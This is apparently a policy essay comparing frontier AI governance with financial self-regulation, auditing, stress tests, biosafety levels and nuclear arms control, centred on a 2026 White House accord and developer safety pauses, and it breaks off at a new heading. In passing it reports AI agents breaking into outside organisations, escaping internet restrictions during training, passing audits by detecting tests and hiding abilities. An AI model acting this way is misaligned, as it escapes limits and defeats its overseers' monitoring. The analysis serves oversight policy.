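On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

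Each company promised four layers of control over its frontier models: monitoring of what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team to check that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board in charge of the results. The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards.

The accord keeps very little of FINRA's model. The industry still pays, but each company pays its own auditor instead of contributing to a common body. A committee inside each company replaces the independent majority on FINRA's board. The regular meetings might produce common standards, but no company has to follow them, and no agency supervises the arrangement. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the document, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties and does not oblige companies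 to publish what the auditors find.

The companies' meetings may be legally risky because competitors who agree on how to run their businesses can break antitrust law. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. Congress would need to write an antitrust exception for safety work into any law creating an AI version of FINRA, as Thomas recommends.

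On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies to set dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls", and they "will aim" for their board committees to have met to review compliance.

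These dates make the promises easier to check, and officials took on a small part of a supervisor's work by setting them. But the auditors are due to start a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor hired in December may therefore have to agree with the company on what counts as a good control, although an independent auditor is supposed to make that judgement separately from the company.

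Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, calls the Accord a positive step in many ways. A broken promise could also have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. The FTC could easily pursue a company that advertised an independent audit and never held one, but it would have much more difficulty with a company that held a superficial audit, because the Accord doesn't specify what an audit must include.

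### Auditing a model like a set of accounts

The four layers closely resemble the system that American law requires for public companies' accounts. Much of that law was passed in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed because it had hidden its debts. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, much of it consulting.

| The Accord | A listed company | What financial law or stock exchange rules add |
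|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models | Controls over payments and bookkeeping | The chief executive must certify the accounts, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones |
| An internal team that checks the controls | An internal audit department | The New York Stock Exchange requires its companies to have one |
| An outside auditor or evaluator | An outside auditor | The auditor may not sell the client most kinds of consulting, and a public board inspects its work |
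| An independent board committee | An audit committee | The committee, not the management, hires the auditor |

The comparison with finance comes from outside commentary on the Accord. National Law Review described the Accord as the usual sequence of management controls, internal testing, independent testing and board oversight, which it also finds in banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies. The passages of the Accord quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* do not mention finance. The drafters may have had company accounts in mind, since "auditor" and "internal controls" are accounting terms, but there is no public evidence that they did.

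The last column matters most, because Enron also had an outside auditor and an audit committee. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the Accord leaves out the rules that make an auditor's opinion trustworthy. Without them, a firm could certify safeguards it had helped design, or agree to examine so little that a good report would mean nothing. She wants auditors to disclose their business ties, explain their methods and submit to reviews of their own work. Although her company sells AI audits and would benefit from such requirements, the history of Enron supports her argument.

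Even with better rules on independence, the Accord's auditors would lack detailed standards like those that accountants use to check a company's books. They are to assess whether controls "are operating as intended", but a program that checks one in every thousand of an agent's actions may operate as its designers intended and still miss nearly everything the agent does.

Auditors also rely on samples. By the rule of three, an auditor who finds nothing wrong with 60 randomly chosen payments can rule out an error rate above about 5 per cent. That is often good enough for accounts, where small errors do little harm. But a sample of that size would almost certainly miss an agent that breaks out of its sandbox once in a million tasks. AI auditors therefore need to attack the safeguards as well as sample the records, which takes different skills. For this reason, Desai wants technical evaluators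 to work alongside people who know how to audit a company's management.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and a partner called AIUC now offer an examination of a company's data controls combined with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. Quarterly testing is frequent by accountants' standards, but a developer can replace a model between tests.

Two states have begun to supply what the Accord lacks. Illinois has passed a law requiring safety audits, without which a company with something to hide could decline to hire an auditor. In the autumn of 2026, California created a process for validating AI auditors, which can help keep companies from hiring bad ones. Listed companies face both kinds of rule in financial auditing. Congress is considering a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers internal risk management and independent evaluation.

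### Who controls the regulator

Critics of the FINRA model say that the largest firms would end up running their own regulator, and they can cite FINRA's own record. Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, as saying that some large brokerages find an occasional fine cheaper than obeying the rules. In 2021 FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labelled none in the first year, although SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG advises on lawsuits over investments, so it has some interest in finding misconduct, but that interest doesn't easily explain why FINRA labelled no firms at all.

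An AI self-regulator would be easier for its members to capture than a financial one. No single firm matters very much to a financial body with more than 3,000 members, but an AI body might have five or six members, each paying a large share of its budget and employing many of the people it would want to hire.

Thomas proposes a board designed to prevent this. Developers would elect the industry's governors together instead of each appointing one, and independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. A new independent governor would need majority support from each group, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Only the board could remove a governor. Funding would come from a levy on companies that supply computing power, so that developers couldn't use their fees as leverage.

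The double vote is the weak point in this design. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, but his rule also lets the industry reject anyone known for being hard on it. Letting the industry comment on candidates but not veto them would keep most of the benefit. The levy is also less neutral than it looks, because some suppliers of computing power, such as Google, also develop frontier models. The Council on Foreign Relations recommends a stricter division, in which AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment but not for the work of defining what "safe" means.

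An independent majority can also become less independent over time. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a worry about "composition drift", in which public members develop their own conflicts of interest. A governor who hopes to advise an AI company after leaving the board meets the independence rules but has a reason to be lenient.

Thomas would give the supervisor several powers to use against a lazy or captured self-regulatory body. The supervisor could demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. This combines two existing powers. The agency that oversees the electricity grid can order its self-regulatory body to propose a standard but can't punish a poor proposal, while the SEC can change the rules of the bodies it supervises. Thomas thinks the threat would usually be enough, because companies would rather write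 a rule themselves than have one imposed on them.

Thomas also expects developers to want the rules enforced against their competitors. That is plausible where a rule burdens one company more than another, but it fails where a rule burdens all of them, such as a requirement to delay a release until monitoring improves. Those may be the rules that matter most. Thomas therefore wants the self-regulatory body to have a legal duty to enforce the rules, and would let the supervisor act directly against a developer or punish the body for neglecting its work.

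The supervisor may be hard to staff. Thomas would move CAISI's testing work out of its parent standards institute and make that work the core of the new agency. But CAISI's director resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. A government that excludes people with experience at frontier developers will have few experts to choose from.

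The body would also face political pressure through its supervisor. Thomas points out that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, and he sees a private board as the best remaining protection against political interference. That protection is partial, because in his design the supervisor approves the board's budget and can edit its rules. He would limit those edits to the board's assigned subjects and let courts review them.

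### From investors to catastrophes

FINRA exists mainly to protect investors from dishonest or careless brokers. It can do much of its work after the harm because the victims usually survive and can complain, and a firm can often repay them. These conditions do not hold for the worst AI accidents.

FINRA has also missed large dangers near the edge of its remit. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources gave its predecessor credible warnings that Allen Stanford, a Texan financier, was selling fraudulent certificates of deposit. A committee of FINRA's board later found that staff had failed to investigate properly, partly because they doubted that certificates from an offshore bank counted as securities. The fraud grew to about $7 billion before the SEC stopped it in 2009. An AI body that tests for a list of dangers could similarly ignore one that is not on the list.

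An AI body might also have to protect national security secrets, such as a newly discovered way to attack power stations. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that no FINRA examination has ever produced such a secret. The body's access to every developer's unreleased models would also make it a prime target for spies. The SEC, Bessent's reported choice of supervisor, lacks the technical expertise and security clearances for this work.

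Thomas's enforcement plan goes well beyond what FINRA does. Examiners would audit developers from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and even models meant only for internal use would need to pass safety tests. The body would handle ordinary violations with measures such as extra testing, while the supervisor would keep the power to suspend a model already in use. That division also reflects a legal limit. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in a case brought by the brokerage Alpine Securities that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body might likewise be unable to shut down a dangerous model alone, so the supervisor would need staff who could act within hours.

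The electricity grid is a better precedent for preventing catastrophes than the stock market. After a blackout in 1965, American utilities founded a council to write reliability standards, which companies followed voluntarily. In August 2003 another blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that companies had broken several of the council's standards, and Congress made such standards compulsory in 2005. Self-regulation can therefore target rare disasters as well as misconduct. But the voluntary stage lasted almost four decades and ended only after a disaster, although engineers had known what good practice was. This supports Yoshua Bengio, who told Kahn's readers that a voluntary start is understandable only with "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules. Hassabis would move to compulsory rules when the tests prove effective,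 but he sets no date, and the Accord allows only that legislation may make sense "over time".

### The lesson of 2008

The financial crisis of 2008 is a problem for anyone who recommends finance as a model of safety. Banks had packaged home loans into securities, and the issuers of these securities paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. An issuer that disliked one agency's likely grade could go to another. Moody's, one of these agencies, later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006, according to the official inquiry into the crisis.

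The ratings also weakened a second safeguard, the capital that regulators require banks to hold. Capital is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. Under the American rules of the time, a bank with $100 of ordinary home loans needed $4 of capital. If it swapped them for top-rated securities made from similar loans, it needed only $1.60. A mistaken rating therefore misled investors about the risk and also reduced the bank's protection against it. Firms could also fail while meeting the capital rules. When the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, the SEC's chairman said that its capital had been well above the required level throughout.

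The same mistake could happen with AI if many people relied on the same test. Suppose a developer's auditor passes a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. If the government, insurers and hospitals all treat the pass as proof of safety, they will all be wrong at once, and the hospitals may give the model more access than they would have without an audit.

The Council on Foreign Relations compares an industry-funded AI body with the rating agencies because both take money from the companies they judge. The comparison is only partly right, because issuers could choose among rating agencies, while a broker can't choose a more lenient alternative to FINRA. A single compulsory AI body would therefore stop companies from shopping around for a lenient judge, though it would still depend on the industry's money. Under the Accord, each company selects its own auditor,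 so the arrangement is closer to the ratings market of 2006 than to FINRA.

### What stress tests would add

Bank regulators responded to the financial crisis with stress tests. In 2009 the US Federal Reserve estimated how much each of the 19 largest American banks would lose in the same hypothetical recession, with falling house prices and high unemployment. It published the results, which showed that ten banks needed about $75 billion more capital in total. Large banks now take such tests regularly, and a poor result can restrict what they pay their shareholders.

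A stress test checks whether an institution would survive if something went badly wrong. Like an emergency planner's scenario, it requires no estimate of how likely the event is. A supervisor could tell every frontier developer to assume that an AI agent has obtained an administrator's password at midnight, on a day when the monitoring program has failed. Each company would have to rehearse the scenario on isolated machines and show how long its staff took to notice and what the agent could have reached by then. Because every company would face the same scenario, the supervisor could compare them and might discover that several depended on the same supplier of monitoring software, which the Accord's auditors could easily miss because they work for one company at a time.

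Stress testing depends on choosing the right scenario and making it severe enough. In the harsher of the two 2009 scenarios, unemployment averaged 8.9 per cent that year, but the actual figure was 9.3 per cent. In July 2011 the Belgian-French bank Dexia passed a European test that understated the risk of government debt, and it needed a rescue that October. AI supervisors would have less history than bankers to draw on, so they should change the scenarios often and let outsiders propose some.

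According to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*, the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October 2026 to show how they would defend themselves against attacks that use AI. A joint exercise could test a bank and an AI developer on the same attack. It would show whether the developer could cut off the attacker's access before the bank's defences failed, and whether the two companies knew whom to call.

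## Biosafety levels and pandemics

Biologists who handle dangerous microbes try to decide in advance how much protection each experiment needs, and in 2023 Anthropic adapted their system of biosafety levels for its AI models. People who want to slow AI down also cite the biologists who halted some of their own experiments in 1974. They cite epidemiologists too, who can calculate how much harm a short delay in responding does when a danger grows exponentially.

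### Four levels of containment

American laboratories sort their precautions into four biosafety levels (BSL), each of which adds to the one below.

| Level | Typical organism | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* | Hand-washing and an ordinary bench |
| BSL-2 | Salmonella, which causes food poisoning | Limited access, and a ventilated cabinet for work that could create spray |
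| BSL-3 | The tuberculosis bacterium, which spreads through the air | All open work in cabinets, two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inwards |
| BSL-4 | Marburg virus, which is often fatal and has no licensed vaccine | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, in an isolated zone |

A biosafety level describes a piece of work, not an organism, as the trade publication Lab Manager stresses. Biologists start from the organism's risk group, which reflects how ill it makes people, how it spreads and whether doctors can treat it. They then consider what they plan to do with it, in what volume and at what concentration. A hospital can test swabs for the Covid virus at BSL-2, but a laboratory that grows the virus needs BSL-3. The WHO found that earlier editions of its biosafety manual had led people to infer the level directly from the risk group, so in the fourth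 edition it gave more weight to the procedure and the competence of the staff.

Biologists start with a high level of containment when they know little about an organism. According to Florida State University's *BSL-4*, laboratories should handle close relatives of BSL-4 agents at that level until they have enough data to decide whether a lower level is enough. The standard American manual, the CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is advisory, but funders and universities make compliance a condition of research grants.

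The precautions work only if the assessment behind them is right. In 2004, researchers in Beijing took SARS virus from a high-containment laboratory and used it in an ordinary one, thinking they had killed it. Some of the virus was still alive, and the resulting outbreak infected nine people and killed one.

### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASL) "loosely" on biosafety levels in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect that September. The policy dealt with catastrophes, meaning events that would not have happened without the AI model and that were on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

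ASL-1 covered models that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which might produce some information useful for a biological weapon, but too unreliably to matter. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded half the time on tasks that tested for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model.

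If a model showed one of these abilities, Anthropic had to have the matching safeguards ready. Containment measures, mainly against theft of the weights, had to be in place before the company trained or stored the model, and deployment measures before anybody used it. ASL-3, for example, required that leading experts be unable to get seriously dangerous help from the model after trying for dozens of hours on each subject. If Anthropic could not meet a level's requirements in time, it would pause.

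A model might cross a threshold during training, so Anthropic planned a safety margin. It would test the model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the amount of training computation adjusted for better techniques. It intended the tests to trigger a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided a warning at one test would then have reached only two-thirds of the dangerous amount by the next.

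Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed its tests in one field to establish the margin. Its methods could not reliably predict how much more computation a model would need to reach the threshold.

In May 2025, Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards, applying them to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model needed them. Biologists likewise handle a poorly understood relative of a BSL-4 virus at BSL-4 until they know more about it. Starting with the stricter safeguards is the part of the biosafety comparison that has worked best in practice. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic added programs that block help with making biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls. One of these controls limits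 how fast data can leave the company's computers. Because the model's weights are a very large file, the limit would slow a thief copying them and give staff a better chance of noticing.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic explains that if one developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The policy therefore separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. For its own part, Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, publish safety goals and report on its risks every three to six months.

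Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its serious competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. It says it fears a close race in which some competitors are careless, but it does not promise a delay in that situation.

Anthropic (2026) also admitted that its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Some safeguards for higher levels may also be beyond what any single company can do. The research institute RAND had judged that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

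The change alarmed people who had taken the pledge as binding. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund say they too first reacted rather negatively. But they point out that since 2024 a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. A company that must pause at a threshold also has a reason not to admit reaching it. On balance, they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep.

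They are probably right about that choice, but a pause would have given the public a costly signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious. As Williams and Freund note, a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending a release would not cause the same reaction. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it might pause in other situations too. According to the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it "would strongly consider" doing so, but the decision is entirely the company's.

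Anthropic also stopped listing the controls that future models will need, because it found such lists too rigid. It now asks what argument a developer should be able to make that its models are safe. Biosafety experts had also already moved from fixed lists towards case-by-case assessment. But the American university committees that review genetic experiments must include outsiders, and a funder can withdraw a grant, whereas at Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

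### A danger measured afterwards

A laboratory that orders Marburg virus knows what it will receive, but an AI developer has to train a model before testing what it can do, so a dangerous model may already exist when testing starts. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2023, when it wrote that its higher safety levels described systems nobody had ever built. Around the time of that year's AI summit at Bletchley Park, Anthropic asked people to imagine that any new model of car might unexpectedly reach supersonic speed.

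Biologists learned about Marburg virus from an outbreak in 1967, when laboratory workers in Marburg, Frankfurt and Belgrade caught an unknown disease from monkeys imported for vaccine work. Thirty-one people fell ill and seven died. AI developers are trying to assign the right safety level without a comparable incident to learn from.

Developers can reduce the problem by testing models during training, as Anthropic planned to, but a partly trained model may perform worse than the finished one. Unlike a virus, a sufficiently capable model might also conceal its abilities from testers, as Anthropic warned.

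Biosafety levels also have no equivalent of a product launch. Biologists keep Marburg virus contained for as long as they have it, while an AI developer wants to let customers use its model as soon as possible. Anthropic's containment measures follow the biological example, but its deployment measures are closer to the approval of medicines. The name "AI Safety Level 3" may suggest a sealed room to people who don't know the public can use the model.

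### The moratorium of 1974

Biologists faced the same problem as AI developers when they created organisms that had never existed. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found a simple way to splice DNA into bacteria, which many laboratories could soon use.

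In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider guidelines, and called for an international meeting. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

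About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research, with containment matched to the estimated risk, and to keep avoiding the most dangerous experiments. They also wanted researchers to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, a barrier that did not depend on staff being careful. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines with four levels of physical containment, which the researchers it funded had to follow. The NIH relaxed the guidelines from 1978 onwards because no harm had appeared.

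People still disagree about why this went well. Berg thought scientists had earned the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves. He also thought it helped that most of them worked in public institutions, without the commercial interests that came later. Critics such as the historian Susan Wright argue that the organisers kept the agenda narrow by leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering people, and that they wanted to keep legislators away. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later decided the fears had been groundless, which would mean the rules never had to contain a real hazard.

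These explanations are compatible. Asilomar is good evidence that a small scientific community can stop specific experiments for seven months when one funder pays for much of the work and nobody has a product to sell yet, but it is weak evidence that the safeguards prevented a disaster.

### Gain-of-function research

In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Such work, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, is called gain-of-function research. Influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in January 2012, but it lasted a year.

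The American government imposed a longer pause in October 2014. That summer, staff at one federal laboratory had been at risk of exposure to live anthrax, and workers at another site had found forgotten vials of smallpox. The White House suspended new funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more easily spread through the air among mammals. It also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The suspension ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review of such proposals before funding.

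This research resembles AI training more closely than ordinary work with a known virus does, because in both cases people create the dangerous ability and can only estimate its strength beforehand. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, suggest that governments require AI companies to assess risks in a similar way, in secure facilities before deployment. A review closer to the biological one would take place before training. Anthropic's 2023 policy included an early form of this. Staff were to forecast a model's abilities before each training run, but the forecasts would not bind the company.

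The government could stop gain-of-function research by withholding funding. Frontier AI developers get their money from investors and customers, so a government would need a legal power to stop a training run.

### Pausing AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, brought AI researchers to Asilomar, where they adopted 23 principles. Each principle needed the support of at least 90 per cent of the participants. One principle was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. But nobody had stopped any experiments beforehand or agreed to stop any afterwards, and no funder turned the principles into rules.

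On 22 March 2023 the same institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading developer announced a pause in response, and Musk launched a competing company, xAI, within months. The letter gave no way to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4. Berg and his colleagues had also given up experiments of their own and asked others to do the same, whereas most of the 2023 signatories were not training such systems.

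The developers themselves initiated the pauses of 2026, mostly after accidents. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI stopped some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and described its own measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September an OpenAI agent got past its internet restrictions during training, and the company announced a wider halt.

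| Who paused | What stopped | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biologists | Two kinds of DNA experiment | July 1974 to February 1975 | An agreement at Asilomar on graded containment |
| US government | New funding for some gain-of-function research | October 2014 to December 2017 | A new review of proposals |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks in the summer of 2026 | OpenAI's own decision |
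| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August 2026 | OpenAI's own decision |
| Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks in the summer of 2026 | Anthropic's own decision |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | From September 2026, with no end date announced | OpenAI would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards |

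Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "critical" hacking ability, the highest capability threshold in the company's framework. OpenAI therefore paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, much as Anthropic had planned to do in 2023.

These pauses weaken Anthropic's case for dropping its pledge, at least for short delays. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run, so it had kept its place among the leaders despite stopping for a few weeks. It might have lost that place if it had paused for a year. The biologists had an advantage because they had agreed on a common condition for resuming, while each AI company decided for itself when it was safe enough.

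Amodei tried to address this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, which proposed embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators because it could not do the rest alone. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and that Musk posted "Dario is right". But Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down, and President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press. The White House Accord later that month committed the companies to controls and audits but not to a slower pace.

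### Ten days' delay

Many people who want early action on AI argue from the mathematics of epidemics. If cases double every three days, they multiply by 2^(10/3), or about ten, in ten days, so an outbreak of 100 cases becomes one of 1,000. Suppose restrictions then halve new infections every week. The number of infections still to come depends on how many people are infected when the restrictions start, so waiting ten days makes the rest of the outbreak about ten times as large. Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman estimated in 2020 that starting American restrictions a week earlier that March would have prevented roughly half of the Covid deaths reported by early May.

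AI capability has also grown exponentially by one well-known measure. The evaluator METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that this "time horizon" had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic later each estimated a doubling time of about four months.

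If time horizons double every four months, they grow by only about 6 per cent in ten days and take around 13 months to grow tenfold. The argument therefore applies to delays in legislation, but it doesn't justify panic over a few days. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei compared politicians to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He worried that policymakers' early steps were at least a year behind the technology. If the trend continued, time horizons would grow eightfold during a one-year lag and 512-fold during a three-year lag.

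Each case in an epidemic is a person who is ill and may infect others, so the number of cases is a fair guide to deaths. A time horizon describes what a model can do in a test, and harm does not necessarily rise in proportion to it. If the horizon grows eightfold, from two hours to sixteen, the model may become able to help a criminal with an attack that takes an expert ten hours, and the harm from such attacks could rise from almost nothing to a great deal. A spammer who needs only two minutes of work may gain nothing. The harm also depends on how many people misuse the model, whether its safeguards hold and how well the victims have protected themselves.

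Even capability has become hard to measure. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached that limit in the spring of 2026. Anthropic has also had trouble with its threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. It revised the definition in April and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

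The argument is stronger when applied to preparation time. If a safeguard takes L months to build and capability doubles every d months, developers have to start building it when capability is at 2^(−L/d) of the dangerous level. If the work takes a year and capability doubles every four months, they have to start at one-eighth of that level. Anthropic described its ASL-3 safeguards in September 2023 and first activated them 20 months later. Capability that doubles every four months would grow 32-fold in that time, so a government that waited for a dangerous model before ordering safeguards would be very late.

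Acting early also means acting on false alarms. In 1976, after a new swine flu infected soldiers at an American army base, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people. No epidemic came, and officials stopped the programme in December because some of those vaccinated had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. Early action is easiest to defend when it is cheap or reversible, such as adding security measures that an AI developer will need anyway, while a long ban on training needs better evidence.

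### Alongside pandemics and nuclear war

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

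Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address that September, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in October, a week before the Bletchley summit. At the summit, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named biotechnology as a field of particular concern. The statement may have influenced Sunak less than this sequence suggests, because he had discussed existential threats with the heads of the same three companies six days before it appeared.

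The statement says how important the risk is but recommends no policy, so people who disagreed about licences, pauses and treaties could all sign it. Officials had to look elsewhere for specific policies. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. He set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The order also promoted the screening of customers who buy synthetic DNA, which someone might use to build a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

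Making AI risk a priority alongside pandemics may also lead to less action than the comparison suggests. In December 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, governments decided to negotiate a pandemic agreement. They adopted it in May 2025, without the United States, and left the rules for sharing samples of dangerous pathogens to later talks.

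## Nuclear weapons control

Governments have negotiated over nuclear weapons since 1945, often with rivals they expected to fight one day. People who want international control of advanced AI have borrowed from nearly every stage of those negotiations. They cite an American offer to hand the atomic bomb to an international authority, the inspectors who now monitor the world's uranium, and the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

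### The offer of 1946

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission, and the American government needed a proposal for it. A committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson and the public administrator David Lilienthal asked a group of consultants, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, for a plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces what happened to that plan.

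The consultants doubted that inspectors could police atomic plants owned by national governments. They wanted a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own every uranium mine and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Any mine opened by a national government would then break the agreement, so inspectors would not have to guess its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that no side would hold all of them if the agreement collapsed. According to an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first bombs, the plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

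President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work and rewrote the plan. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with his own plan.

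| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | The Authority | The Authority, but private firms may mine and refine uranium | National governments |
| First step | Countries reveal their facilities in stages | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
| When America gives up its bombs | At the end, with no date | Once the controls work | Within three months |
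| Punishment | Little detail | "Immediate, swift, and sure", with no veto in the Security Council | Each country's own laws, and the veto stays |

The order of the steps was a serious obstacle. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to reveal its only two bargaining assets, its uranium deposits and the state of its research, before America decided whether to continue. Inspection was also a problem under any timetable, because a search thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them what to bomb.

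Neither government wanted an agreement badly enough to accept these risks. Stalin had committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Many American officials thought their monopoly would last for years and help them in other disputes. By the middle of 1946 both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

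Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan failed for so many reasons that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. They are more surprised that international control got as far as it did. They infer that a frightening technology and a sense of crisis can turn a proposal that would normally sound naive into official policy, but that much of the support will be shallow. Some of Baruch's team, for example, backed international control only as long as America had to give up nothing important.

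An AI treaty could go wrong at the first step in the same way. Suppose it began with every country declaring its data centres, while the leading country kept training new models until the inspectors were satisfied. The other countries would have revealed their weaknesses and received nothing in return. A better first step would require both sides to make a concession at the same time, such as admitting inspectors to one large data centre each in the same week.

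Zaidi and Dafoe also list ways the comparison fails. For example, no AI system has destroyed a city. Once a country can retaliate after a surprise attack, it gains little from more nuclear weapons, whereas AI has no obvious point at which a bigger lead stops being useful. They add that the 1940s are a single case, and that one large shock might have changed the outcome. The outcome is therefore weak evidence about AI. The obstacles are more informative, because negotiators can check whether each is present again.

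### A lead of four years

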